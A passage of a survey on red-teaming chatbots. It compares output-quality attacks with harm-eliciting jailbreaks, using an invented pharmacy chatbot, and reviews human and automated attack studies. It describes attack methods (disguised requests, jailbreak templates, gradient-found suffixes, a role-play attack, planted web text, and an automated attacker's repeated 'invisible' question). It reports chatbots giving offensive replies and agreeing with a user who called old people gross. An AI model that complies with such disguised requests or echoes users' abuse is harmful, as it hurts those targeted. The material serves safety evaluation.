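A harm test is a prohibition. The developer names a class of inputs C and a set of forbidden outputs F, and requires that

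for every x in C: M(x) is not in F

Michel and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it violated the output-quality condition. Tianxing He and James Glass looked for violations of the prohibition on harmful output, and their input set C contained anything a user could type. An attacker needs two inputs and their replies to prove an output-quality failure, but a single reply can prove a harm failure.

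The prohibition needs two adjustments before anyone can use it. The first concerns chance, since a model that samples its words may produce a forbidden reply only occasionally. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. A developer may therefore have to narrow C, for example to messages below a certain length, and settle for a limit δ on the probability of failure:

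for every x in C: P(M(x) is in F) ≤ δ

The other adjustment is that F should contain forbidden pairs of message and reply, because a reply can be harmful after one message and harmless after another. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, give the example of "I agree with you" as an answer to an abusive remark. They cite a study in which language models were three times as likely to agree with toxic messages as with neutral ones.

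### A pharmacy chatbot

Suppose that a pharmacy has a chatbot on its website and sells a painkiller whose leaflet allows four tablets a day. (The medicine and all figures for the chatbot are invented.) For the output-quality test, a tester asks "How many tablets can I take in a day?" and then asks again with "tablets" misspelt. For the harm test, the tester plays a user who wants help taking far more than the limit and disguises the request. Here are four ways the chatbot might respond:

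| Chatbot | Correctly spelt question | Misspelt question | Disguised request | Output-quality test | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four | Four | Declines | Pass | Pass |
| B | Four | Two | Declines | Fail | Pass |
| C | Four | Four | Gives the advice | Pass | Fail |
| D | Two | Two | Declines | Pass | Pass |

Chatbot D passes both tests although it is always wrong about the dose. The output-quality condition only detects inconsistency, so the tester also needs a reference answer, in this case the leaflet.

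A chatbot that answered every message with "Please ask the pharmacist" would pass both tests too. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform that runs more than 40 tests on language models, deals with this by scoring the same reply in different ways. A model that says it lacks the information passes the tests for invented facts but fails the tests for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

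The misspelt question must keep its original meaning. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) describes a test that alters articles by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing, or swapping letters before a model processes them. The letter-swapping version also deletes some words. If it deleted "child's" from a question about a child's dose, the chatbot should give a different answer.

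The disguised request can be as long and strange as the attacker likes, provided that it still serves the same goal. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) defines a safety benchmark as a set of pairs, each with a plainly worded harmful goal g and an attack prompt p that disguises it. The judge returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one:

J(g, M(p)) = 0 or 1

The judge sees the goal and the model's reply. It needs no model answer, because any reply that avoids the harmful behaviour is acceptable.

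The pharmacy still has to decide what belongs in F, and a ready-made list may not suit it. For example, one of the judges that Deniz and colleagues use is Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its forbidden categories include expert-level medical guidance. That rule may be reasonable for a general assistant, but read strictly, it would forbid chatbot A's correct answer about the dose, which is the kind of answer the pharmacy installed a chatbot to give.

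Anyone who buys a specialised medical model would still need to run the harm test. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites MedSafetyBench, a benchmark on which publicly available medical models often fell short of standards based on medical ethics.

### Who gets hurt, and how often

The customer who misspells "tablets" is harmed by a failure they did nothing to provoke. The user who disguises a dangerous request is attacking the chatbot's restrictions, but may also be the person who takes the tablets. If the tablets are for somebody else, that person gets hurt. In any of these cases, the pharmacy may face complaints or legal claims.

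Which remedies work depends on whether the user is a victim or an attacker. A clarifying question such as "Did you mean tablets?" lets an honest customer say yes and get a better answer, but it gives an attacker another chance to reword the request.

Suppose that the chatbot receives 10,000 questions a day, that 1,000 contain a misspelling, and that it answers 2% of those incorrectly because of the misspelling. That makes 20 wrong answers a day. A developer who halves the error rate helps ten customers a day, even if the worst misspelling still causes a mistake every time. The relevant figure is an average, weighted by how often customers send each input:

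average loss = Σ P(x) × loss(x)

An average is misleading when somebody chooses the input. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that an attacker may be able to cause every time a failure that happens by accident once in a million times. At 10,000 questions a day, a one-in-a-million wording would turn up about once every 100 days. If someone posts that wording online, hundreds of people could send it the same afternoon. The developer then needs to know the worst case:

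worst case = the highest value of P(M(x) is in F) for any x in C

Qi and colleagues choose between the average and the worst case based on whether there is an attacker, not on whether the concern is quality or harm. An ordinary customer may receive a harmful reply by accident, and the pharmacy would want to know how often that happens on average. The worst case matters when, for example, a competitor trying to embarrass the pharmacy might search for the one misspelling that produces an absurd dose.

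Qi and colleagues recommend testing protective measures separately with and without an attacker. In their view, safety training and filters reduce accidental harm even though attackers can easily get round them. They admit that the boundary between the two cases is unclear when users provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as some did with Tay.

### A wrong answer that injures someone

Now suppose the chatbot answers the correctly spelt question with "You can take up to four tablets a day" and the misspelt one with "You can take up to fourteen tablets a day." A customer who trusts the second answer could be poisoned.

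An automatic score may not register the danger. The question and the reply each have nine words, and one word changes in each. If we measure similarity by the share of unchanged words and use the original reply as the reference, the source similarity is 8/9 and the relative target loss is 1/9. Michel and colleagues' measure gives

S = 8/9 + 1/9 = 1

An attack succeeds only if S is greater than 1, so this one fails. Human raters would probably do better. On Michel and colleagues' scale, a misspelt question might get 4 out of 5 (same meaning, unnatural expression), and the two replies might get 2 (some key information differs). S would then be 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. But raters could also give a 2 if the chatbot had said "two" instead of "fourteen", because the scale measures difference in meaning, not danger.

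Deng and colleagues include misleading information, such as a wrong diagnosis that endangers a patient, among the safety risks of language models. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also treats wrong medical advice that a user relies on as a safety failure. The pharmacy could follow them and add any dose above the leaflet's limit to F, in which case "fourteen" would violate both conditions.

The harm test would catch this answer only if C included ordinary questions with spelling mistakes. Many harm tests consist of requests that a model ought to refuse, and the customer's question isn't that kind of request. The judge would also have to know the leaflet's limit, so this harm test needs a reference answer after all. A practical solution is to run the misspelt questions once and judge each reply twice, once for accuracy and once for danger.

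### An insult that was not in the source

Suppose the chatbot also translates messages, and it adds an insult when translating a customer's polite complaint for the pharmacist. The translation is wrong and offensive. It harms both the pharmacist and the customer, who appears to have written the insult.

A filter that blocks every output containing an insult would stop this translation, but it would also block an accurate translation of a rude complaint. The forbidden set must therefore consist of pairs in which the source has no insult and the translation has one. Michel and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their measure for attacks that insert a chosen keyword. The output score would reflect whether the keyword is present, and the source score would reflect whether its equivalent is absent.

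This test needs a way to recognise insults in both languages but no reference translation. It would miss a polite mistranslation, such as a request for a refund that becomes a request for a receipt. It would also miss cases where the translator leaves out an insult that the customer wrote, but such an omission is only a quality failure.

### Harmful text that is too muddled to use

A disguised request might get past a chatbot's refusal training but produce only a muddled reply. In a dispute described by Qi and colleagues, critics of research on these attacks argue that such replies are too naive and impractical to be dangerous. From a security perspective, the attack has still broken a protection that the developer relied on.

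The disagreement is about what belongs in F. The muddled reply is a failure if F contains every attempt to comply with a dangerous request, but not if F contains only replies that would help someone do harm. The broader definition suits a developer who wants to know whether the protection works, since a more capable later model with the same weakness might give a usable answer. The narrower definition is better for estimating how dangerous the current model is.

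Incoherence also matters more for some harms than for others. Instructions do harm when somebody follows them, so garbled ones may be useless. A racist insult hurts the person who reads it almost as much when the grammar is bad. Muddled advice about medicines could even be more dangerous than clear advice if a user tries to follow it.

### Does one kind of robustness predict the other?

No published study appears to directly correlate resistance to output-quality attacks with resistance to harm-eliciting attacks across the same models. The closest evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which compared each kind of resistance with general capability.

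They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each robustness test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher robustness score always means a more robust model.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
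|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, replaced words, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language questions with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests with an ending found by gradient search | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Harmful requests in templates written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP | Harmful requests reworded by another language model | −42.8% |

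More capable models did better on the altered questions and, if anything, slightly worse against attacks meant to elicit harmful output. With only 26 models, the correlations for GCG and Human Jailbreaks could be due to chance. Even so, the results give developers no reason to expect more capable models to be harder to misuse.

They do not settle how the two kinds of robustness relate to each other. If two tests have correlations a and b with the same third measure, their correlation with each other must lie between

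ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For AdvGLUE and TAP, this range runs from −0.96 to 0.40, so a strong positive relationship is impossible in this sample. For AdvGLUE++ and GCG, it runs from −0.98 to 0.72, which rules out very little.

There is also a problem with what the language tests measure. The output-quality condition concerns how much a model's answers worsen when questions are altered, but AdvGLUE scores how many altered questions the model answers correctly, without comparing that with its score on the originals. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the unaltered questions had a 61.7% correlation with capability, nearly the same as AdvGLUE scores. A high AdvGLUE score may therefore mainly reflect that a model is good at these questions, altered or not.

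Attack strength may explain part of the contrast. Ren and colleagues also examined 63 adversarially trained image classifiers. Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs correlated at 97.9% with general accuracy, but resistance to pictures altered with the model's gradients correlated at −41.8%. The altered pictures contain nothing harmful and only lead the classifier to give the wrong label, yet the result resembles the one for harmful requests. This suggests that it matters whether an attacker optimised the input. Optimisation can't be the whole explanation, because the Human Jailbreaks are fixed templates and their correlation is also negative.

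A more recent comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), found weak evidence of the opposite. Attacks meant to elicit harmful output tended to succeed less often on larger models, but with seven models the correlation between size and attack success (−0.64) was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Differences in how developers train their models may matter more than size, since attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters but only 30.8% of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion.

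The data for a direct comparison may already exist. Deniz and colleagues tested more than 50 models and scored adversarial robustness and safety separately. But their robustness score also comes from AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, so it has the same weakness. A better study would compare the fall in accuracy when questions are misspelt with the fall in safety when harmful requests are disguised.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) provides a measure of the fall in safety:

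Resilience Gap = share of acceptable replies without an attack − share of acceptable replies under attack

This measure applies the logic of an output-quality test to harm by comparing replies under two conditions. Like the test that chatbot D passed, it can miss a chatbot that gives many unacceptable replies even without an attack. If one chatbot's share of acceptable replies falls from 98% to 90% under attack, its gap is 8 points. Another that falls from 70% to 68% has a gap of only 2 points but gives more than three times as many unacceptable replies under attack. The benchmark treats baseline safety and resistance to attack as related but separate properties, so a developer needs both figures.

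### One problem or two?

Some researchers see worse output and harmful output as a single robustness problem with two loss functions, and the mathematics of the early attacks supports this view. Wallace and colleagues found a trigger for racist output by lowering a sum that falls as racist texts become more likely. Michel and colleagues raised the same sum, computed on the correct translation instead, to make that translation less likely. A programmer could turn the second attack into the first by changing the target text, flipping a sign and dropping the limits on how far the input may change.

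Others argue that eliciting harmful output is a security problem and that bad output is a reliability problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety from security by intention, with safety covering accidents and security covering deliberate attacks. Qi and colleagues similarly define safety as preventing harm to the outside world and security as protecting the system from malicious people. They note that other fields, such as nuclear energy, have long handled the two separately, with different experts and rules.

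But the line between accident and attack does not coincide with the line between bad and harmful output, as the pharmacy shows:

| | Nobody is attacking | Somebody is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse output** | A customer misspells a word and gets the wrong dose | A competitor plants text on a web page so that the chatbot quotes the wrong price |
| **Harmful output** | The chatbot insults a customer who asked an ordinary question | A user disguises a request for dangerous advice |

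People who treat these as two separate problems usually contrast a case like the misspelt question with one like the disguised request. Those cases differ both in the output and in whether anyone is attacking, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The search methods depend little on either difference. The choice of judge depends on the output, and the choice between measuring the average case and the worst case depends on whether there is an attacker.

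The labels affect funding and may affect policy. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded such work separately. They worry that if academics call for "AI safety" rules and mean the term to include attacks, policymakers who define it more narrowly may leave attacks out of the rules.

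Merging the terms can also mislead readers. In their overview of tests, Deniz and colleagues describe the AdvGLUE items as "jailbreak prompts", although they are ordinary language questions altered with typos, paraphrases and similar changes. AdvGLUE doesn't test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, so a pharmacy would be wrong to take a high score as evidence that its chatbot does.

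## Testing dialogue systems with human attackers

The early automated attacks needed a target that a program could measure, such as He and Glass's list of malicious sentences or a toxicity score. They also tended to produce inputs that nobody would type. A human attacker writes ordinary sentences, builds on what the chatbot has just said, and can recognise a bad reply even if it isn't on a list. Deng and colleagues consider human attackers more flexible than test inputs taken from existing text, though more expensive.

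Some users attack chatbots without being paid to, as Tay's did, so a tester who insults a chatbot is imitating some of its future users. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with a chatbot as with another person. It also cites research suggesting that one in ten conversations with a chatbot may include unprovoked abuse.

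### Three rounds against a classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) borrowed the method in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* from computer security, where some people write a program and others look for flaws in it. They trained a classifier to recognise offensive messages, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Then they asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to write messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. They added these messages to the training data, trained a new classifier and repeated the process.

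Workers could win up to five points per session and had two tries at each. Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 messages. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. For comparison, Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. They mixed both collections with nine times as many harmless messages from ordinary chat.

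The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, though they had not become worse attackers. In the third round, the original classifier still let through 83% of their messages, but the newest one caught 78% of those.

The table gives each classifier's F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of offensive messages it caught.

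| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Messages written with no classifier to beat | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus 3,000 messages written with no classifier to beat | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 41.8 |
| Plus round 1 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 | 55.5 |
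| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 67.6 |

Those classifiers score 0 by design, because each round kept only the messages they had missed. The rise from 0 to 67.6 therefore exaggerates the improvement. A fairer comparison is between 67.6 and 41.8, the score of the classifier trained on the same number of offensive messages written without trying to fool a classifier. Even this comparison favours the adversarially trained classifier, since its training and test messages come from the same three rounds.

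The extra training also produced more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, the share of flagged comments that were harmless rose from 15% to 29%. A chatbot that used this classifier as a filter would catch more abuse but also interrupt more harmless conversations.

Workers soon swore much less, because the classifier recognised obscenities. These appeared in 18% of the messages written with no classifier to beat, but in only 1.2% of those from the third round. Use of the word "not" rose from 2.8% to 9.8%. Workers also used figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that are offensive only to a reader who knows something about the people they describe.

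### Offence that depends on context

The message "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is friendly unless it answers the question "Should I hurt myself?" To collect such cases, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation between two people and asked for an offensive reply that the classifier would miss. For example, when one speaker said that they loved to read, a worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count. The workers' average score went back up to 2.89, even though they faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. Their messages were also shorter, because part of the insult came from the conversation.

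This task produced another 3,000 offensive messages. A classifier given only the last message reached an F1 of 59.0, and one also given the earlier conversation, with the last message marked, reached 66.4. Without the marking, adding the conversation raised the score by only 3.7 points. A much simpler classifier, which averages the embeddings of all the words in its input, dropped from 37.1 to 23.6 when given the conversation. Context therefore helps most when the classifier can distinguish the message it has to classify from the earlier ones.

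People wrote all of these messages and the conversations around them. The experiment shows how to build a better filter, but not how often a chatbot itself says something offensive.

### Provoking the chatbot itself

Xu and colleagues, from the same Facebook laboratory, had the attackers talk to a chatbot. A worker and a bot exchanged 14 messages, and the worker tried to goad the bot into an unsafe reply. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and guessed how much of the population would find it unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels.

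The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote roughly a third of these. About 24% of the ten bots' replies were offensive, and 79% of conversations contained at least one offensive reply from a bot.

Workers used hate speech and indirect offensiveness more often than personal attacks or profanity. The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9% of inoffensive ones, including probing questions. Some of these failures came from agreeing with the user. For example, BlenderBot, the main chatbot in the study, agreed when a worker called old people gross.

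The results depended on the workers' instructions and experience as well as on the bots. Many workers began by swearing, which existing filters catch easily. Xu and colleagues then suggested that workers ask open questions about sensitive topics. Under the new instructions, the bots' replies became more offensive even though the workers' messages became less so. Workers also improved with practice, and those who did well on their first task were more likely to come back.

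Workers also succeeded more often as a conversation went on. Each further message from either side raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15%, so the odds were more than five times as high at a bot's seventh reply as at its first. A test that stops after one exchange would miss most of this effect.

### Comparing safety methods on the same conversations

Because workers differ in these ways, comparing bots by their failure rates during collection can be misleading. One version of BlenderBot, trained to use fewer gendered words, gave offensive replies 40% of the time, compared with 29% for the ordinary version. But when Xu and colleagues gave both versions the same 180 conversations to continue, raters judged about 45% of each version's replies unsafe.

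They used these 180 conversations to compare several safety methods. Most add a classifier that checks the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If the classifier flags either, the bot changes the subject to a random harmless topic. After the remark about old people, for example, the protected bot offered to talk about the musician Gary Numan. People also compared the bots in ordinary conversation and chose the one they would rather talk to for a long time.

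| BlenderBot version | Safe replies under attack | Share who preferred it to the unprotected version |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 55.0% | – |
| Fewer gendered words | 55.6% | 50% |
| Filter for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |
| Filter from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 55% |
| Trained to change the subject, no filter | 78.3% | 49% |
| Newer filter, trained on earlier data | 87.2% | 45% |
| Filter trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 47% |
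| The same filter plus the filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |

The bot became significantly less popular only when it used the topic filter alone. With that filter, it changed the subject in 8% of its replies in ordinary conversation, compared with 0.3% with the filter trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Mehrabi and colleagues' raters judged changes of subject irrelevant, but such changes do little harm if the filter rarely interrupts users who aren't attacking the bot.

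Xu and colleagues trained the version without a filter on altered data. Wherever a classifier flagged a message or its reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. This protection is weaker than a good filter, but nobody can remove it just by leaving out a second program, which matters when a developer publishes a model. They also tried to stop the bot from using words on a list of obscenities, but this made little difference because it could still write offensive replies with harmless words.

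The best two results differ by only about four conversations out of 180. The test also favours the filters trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, because workers wrote the test conversations in the same task as that training data. The workers had already written their attacks against six earlier bots, so nobody had looked for weaknesses in the table's two best systems in a live conversation. Even so, one failure was easy to find. When the bot with the 94.4% filter was asked whether it had a least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

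### Nearly 39,000 attacks on larger models

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) scaled up this kind of test at the AI company Anthropic. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks. They chose their own topics and usually talked to the model for one to four turns. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their success from 0 to 4.

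The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types:

- a plain language model, which saw one example conversation before the worker's message
- a prompted model, which saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a second model scored as least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learned to write replies that the second model scored highly

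The second model had been trained on the workers' choices between pairs of replies. Ganguli and colleagues also used such a model to score each conversation by its most harmful reply. By this measure, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other three types. Rejection sampling gave the most protection overall, although RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters. The models with rejection sampling tended to be harmless because they were evasive.

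The finding about size is less secure than it looks. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, including RLHF. The automatic score did show one, but RLHF trains a model to do well on this kind of score. Mehrabi and colleagues' defence had a similar advantage when they evaluated it with the classifier it used. Each larger RLHF model also learned from a larger scoring model, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a larger chatbot from the benefit of a better scoring model.

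The prompted models did no better than the plain ones. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same 14 examples had made models much less toxic in an earlier test that used a fixed set of text openings. They suggest that those openings were less adversarial than a live conversation. If so, a developer who had relied on the earlier test would have overestimated how well the examples protect a model against human attackers.

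The workers found failures that a list of insults would have missed. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common categories included hate speech and violence, but also non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, where attacks succeeded relatively often. Reviewers also often used the label "other", even though they had 20 categories. In 916 attacks from the full collection, workers asked for personal information, and the model answered some of these with invented addresses.

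### Did the attack work?

Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful", so the workers had to decide for themselves. Three reviewers then rated the 1,000 sampled attacks on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

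A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 on whether the attack had succeeded. Excluding the attacker raised the second figure to 0.55.

If reviewers count 35% of attacks as successful, which is about how often the workers claimed success, two reviewers assigning labels at random at that rate would agree 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.55 then means that real reviewers agree on about 80% of attacks. Since they disagree on about one in five, a difference of a few points between two models may depend on who did the rating.

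### Who does the testing

About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a template and changed only the group they wanted the model to insult, which let them complete more paid tasks quickly. Ganguli and colleagues checked that their main results held after adjusting for differences in the workers' ability, but this adjustment can't add the attacks that different workers would have thought of.

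Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about their background, 94 were white and one was Hispanic. About two thirds had a degree, twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not test whether a worker's background affected the attacks. Xu and colleagues also used only English-speaking raters in the United States. They acknowledge that accepting a label only when several raters agree may hide remarks that offend a minority.

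Later research supports this concern. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites a study in which members of the stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. If a panel decides by majority vote, the other members can outvote the people a remark insults. Software can't easily stand in for those people. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes an automated method that varies its attacks by adopting different personas, but the method is not meant to reproduce the behavior of real testers from those backgrounds.

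*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reviews evidence that most testing is still in English and that most employees who do it have little training in language, culture, history, law or ethics. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people involved in such testing, none of whom had worked on it with experts from outside computer science. One participant said that a model can be very safe in a single language but fail when a sentence mixes several.

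### Bringing in experts

Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether their workers knew enough to judge some of the replies. Someone without training in chemistry may mistake a confident but useless answer about drugs for a dangerous one. The workers also did not test whole areas. For example, nobody tried to get harmful code from the models, even though the models had learned from computer code. Anthropic's staff found a successful type of attack, based on role play, that was missing from the workers' collection.

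Medical researchers have since given experts a larger part in testing. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) has them rate replies to typical user questions and attack the system on high-risk topics. Some testers also play users who are not hostile. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers describe playing users who had lost a loved one or were thinking of harming themselves.

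Experts are scarce, so some researchers use them only as judges. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), simulated users with different vulnerabilities held 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The researchers then asked 27 doctors with verified licences to rate 375 exchanges on a scale from safe to clearly harmful. This makes good use of the doctors' time, but they can judge only the situations the simulation produced.

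Experts disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three psychiatrists who still disagreed after they had practised with the rating scales and discussed their differences for 90 minutes. Interviews suggested that they had different professional views of good care rather than different readings of the instructions. Longer practice might make such ratings more alike without settling which view is right. A developer may learn more from the reasons for each rating than from the average.

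### The burden on testers

A tester has to think of ways to provoke cruel responses, read them and judge how bad they are. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this can harm testers' mental health in ways specific to the work, because they have to take on an attacker's role. It treats their unmet needs as a workplace safety issue.

Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate and encouraged them to take breaks. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it. They were paid by the hour, so skipping did not reduce their pay. They could also talk to each other and to the researchers in a shared chat channel.

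The reviewers seemed to cope well. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. But these figures come from 49 optional responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing could have left the project or ignored the survey. The survey also covered only the weeks of the project, so it can't rule out later effects. In 2026, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* still described the psychological effects on testers as underexplored.

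Recruiting more diverse testers makes this problem harder, because the people best able to recognise a stereotype are often those it targets, who then have to provoke the system into insulting them. Developers can reduce the burden by asking these testers to advise on what counts as harmful and to check a small sample, while others write most of the attacks.

### Cost and ageing

Ganguli and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, or about $1.54 per attack. Engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Experts cost more and have less time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a development team that decided it could not afford to rely on experts alone. The team planned to have a language model do most of the judging, but found that the criteria its developers had written were too generic. It then organised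 workshops in which experts helped write better ones.

Developers can't collect human attacks once and reuse them indefinitely. In Dinan and colleagues' experiment, the final classifier scored 78.2 on messages from the first round but only 59.9 on those from the third. A developer who tested it only on the first-round messages would have considerably overestimated its performance against current attacks.

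The same thing happened between the two Facebook studies. One of Xu and colleagues' new classifiers scored 85.9 on the messages that workers had written to defeat Dinan and colleagues' classifiers, but only 60.7 on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Age explains only part of the drop, since the newer test also contains longer conversations and replies written by bots. But deployed chatbots face those conditions, and the older test did not show that the classifier would do worse under them. Xu and colleagues add that the meaning of "offensive" also changes, so even an unchanged chatbot needs new tests.

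## Testing dialogue systems with automated attackers

A language model can write attacks in place of crowdworkers. It costs less than they do, and it can produce a new set whenever the developer changes the chatbot.

In the loop from the NIST taxonomy, an attacker model writes a message, the dialogue system replies and a judge scores the reply. To guide the next messages, a tester may show the attacker model its most successful messages and ask for more like them, give it the judge's comments so that it can revise a failed message, or adjust its weights to make successful messages more likely.

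### Half a million questions for one chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this loop to test Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot was a plain language model with a handwritten text placed before each conversation to set its role. The attacker was the same model with a different opening text. The judge was a much smaller version of the model, trained to recognise offensive messages using Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Facebook's collection of human attacks.

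The attacker had to open a conversation with a question. In the simplest method, the researchers gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They collected 500,000 different questions this way, none of them written by hand. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

They then tried three ways of raising that share. The first gave the attacker five of the earlier questions as examples, favouring those that had worked. If r is the judge's probability that the reply to a question was offensive, the chance of picking that question was proportional to e^(r/0.1). A question with r = 0.9 was therefore e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. The second trained the attacker on the successful questions. The third trained that attacker further with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too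 far from its starting point.

The table compares these methods with 2,598 opening questions that crowdworkers wrote for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each question shares with others in the same set, so a higher score means less variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
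| Sampling with examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weak penalty, the attacker provoked more than three times as many offensive replies as the crowdworkers did, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, a question the chatbot answered badly. The 42.3% figure therefore includes many instances of the same weakness.

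An attacker can become more successful without losing this much variety. When the researchers chose examples more strictly for a smaller attacker with 7 billion parameters, the share of offensive replies it drew rose from 4.3% to 13.4%, and its Self-BLEU hardly changed (32.5 to 33.7). However, the share of its own questions that were offensive also rose, from 4.8% to 36.1%, which accounts for part of the gain.

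The automated questions also exposed different failures from those exposed by the human-written ones. Harmless questions drew about five in six of the offensive replies under plain sampling, compared with about a quarter when crowdworkers wrote the questions. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, and 37 of them appeared nowhere in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. They traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it occurred 546 times.

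The researchers tested for other harms by changing the attacker's opening text. When the attacker wrote 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's replies contained one, including real helplines given in the wrong context. A similar test for home addresses found only one, which was invented, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot was unlikely to give out real ones. That conclusion covers only the kind of question the attacker wrote.

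### What replaces the gradient

The method of Perez and colleagues has the same goal as the search for trigger inputs. The search by He and Glass required a list of forbidden sentences and the target model's gradients. Perez and colleagues replaced the list with a classifier, so an offensive reply counts even if nobody had anticipated it. They also wanted questions that a user might ask, which ruled out the nonsense that gradient search often produces.

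In reinforcement learning, their attacker tries to maximise

(1 − α) × average reward − α × distance from the starting model

The reward is −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability of an offensive reply, so it is 0.69 at r = 0.5 and 2.3 at r = 0.9. The distance term penalizes moving away from the starting model, which writes fluent questions, so it serves the same purpose as He and Glass's plausibility term. The three penalties in the table correspond to α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

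There is still a gradient, but it belongs to the attacker. After each question, the update is roughly

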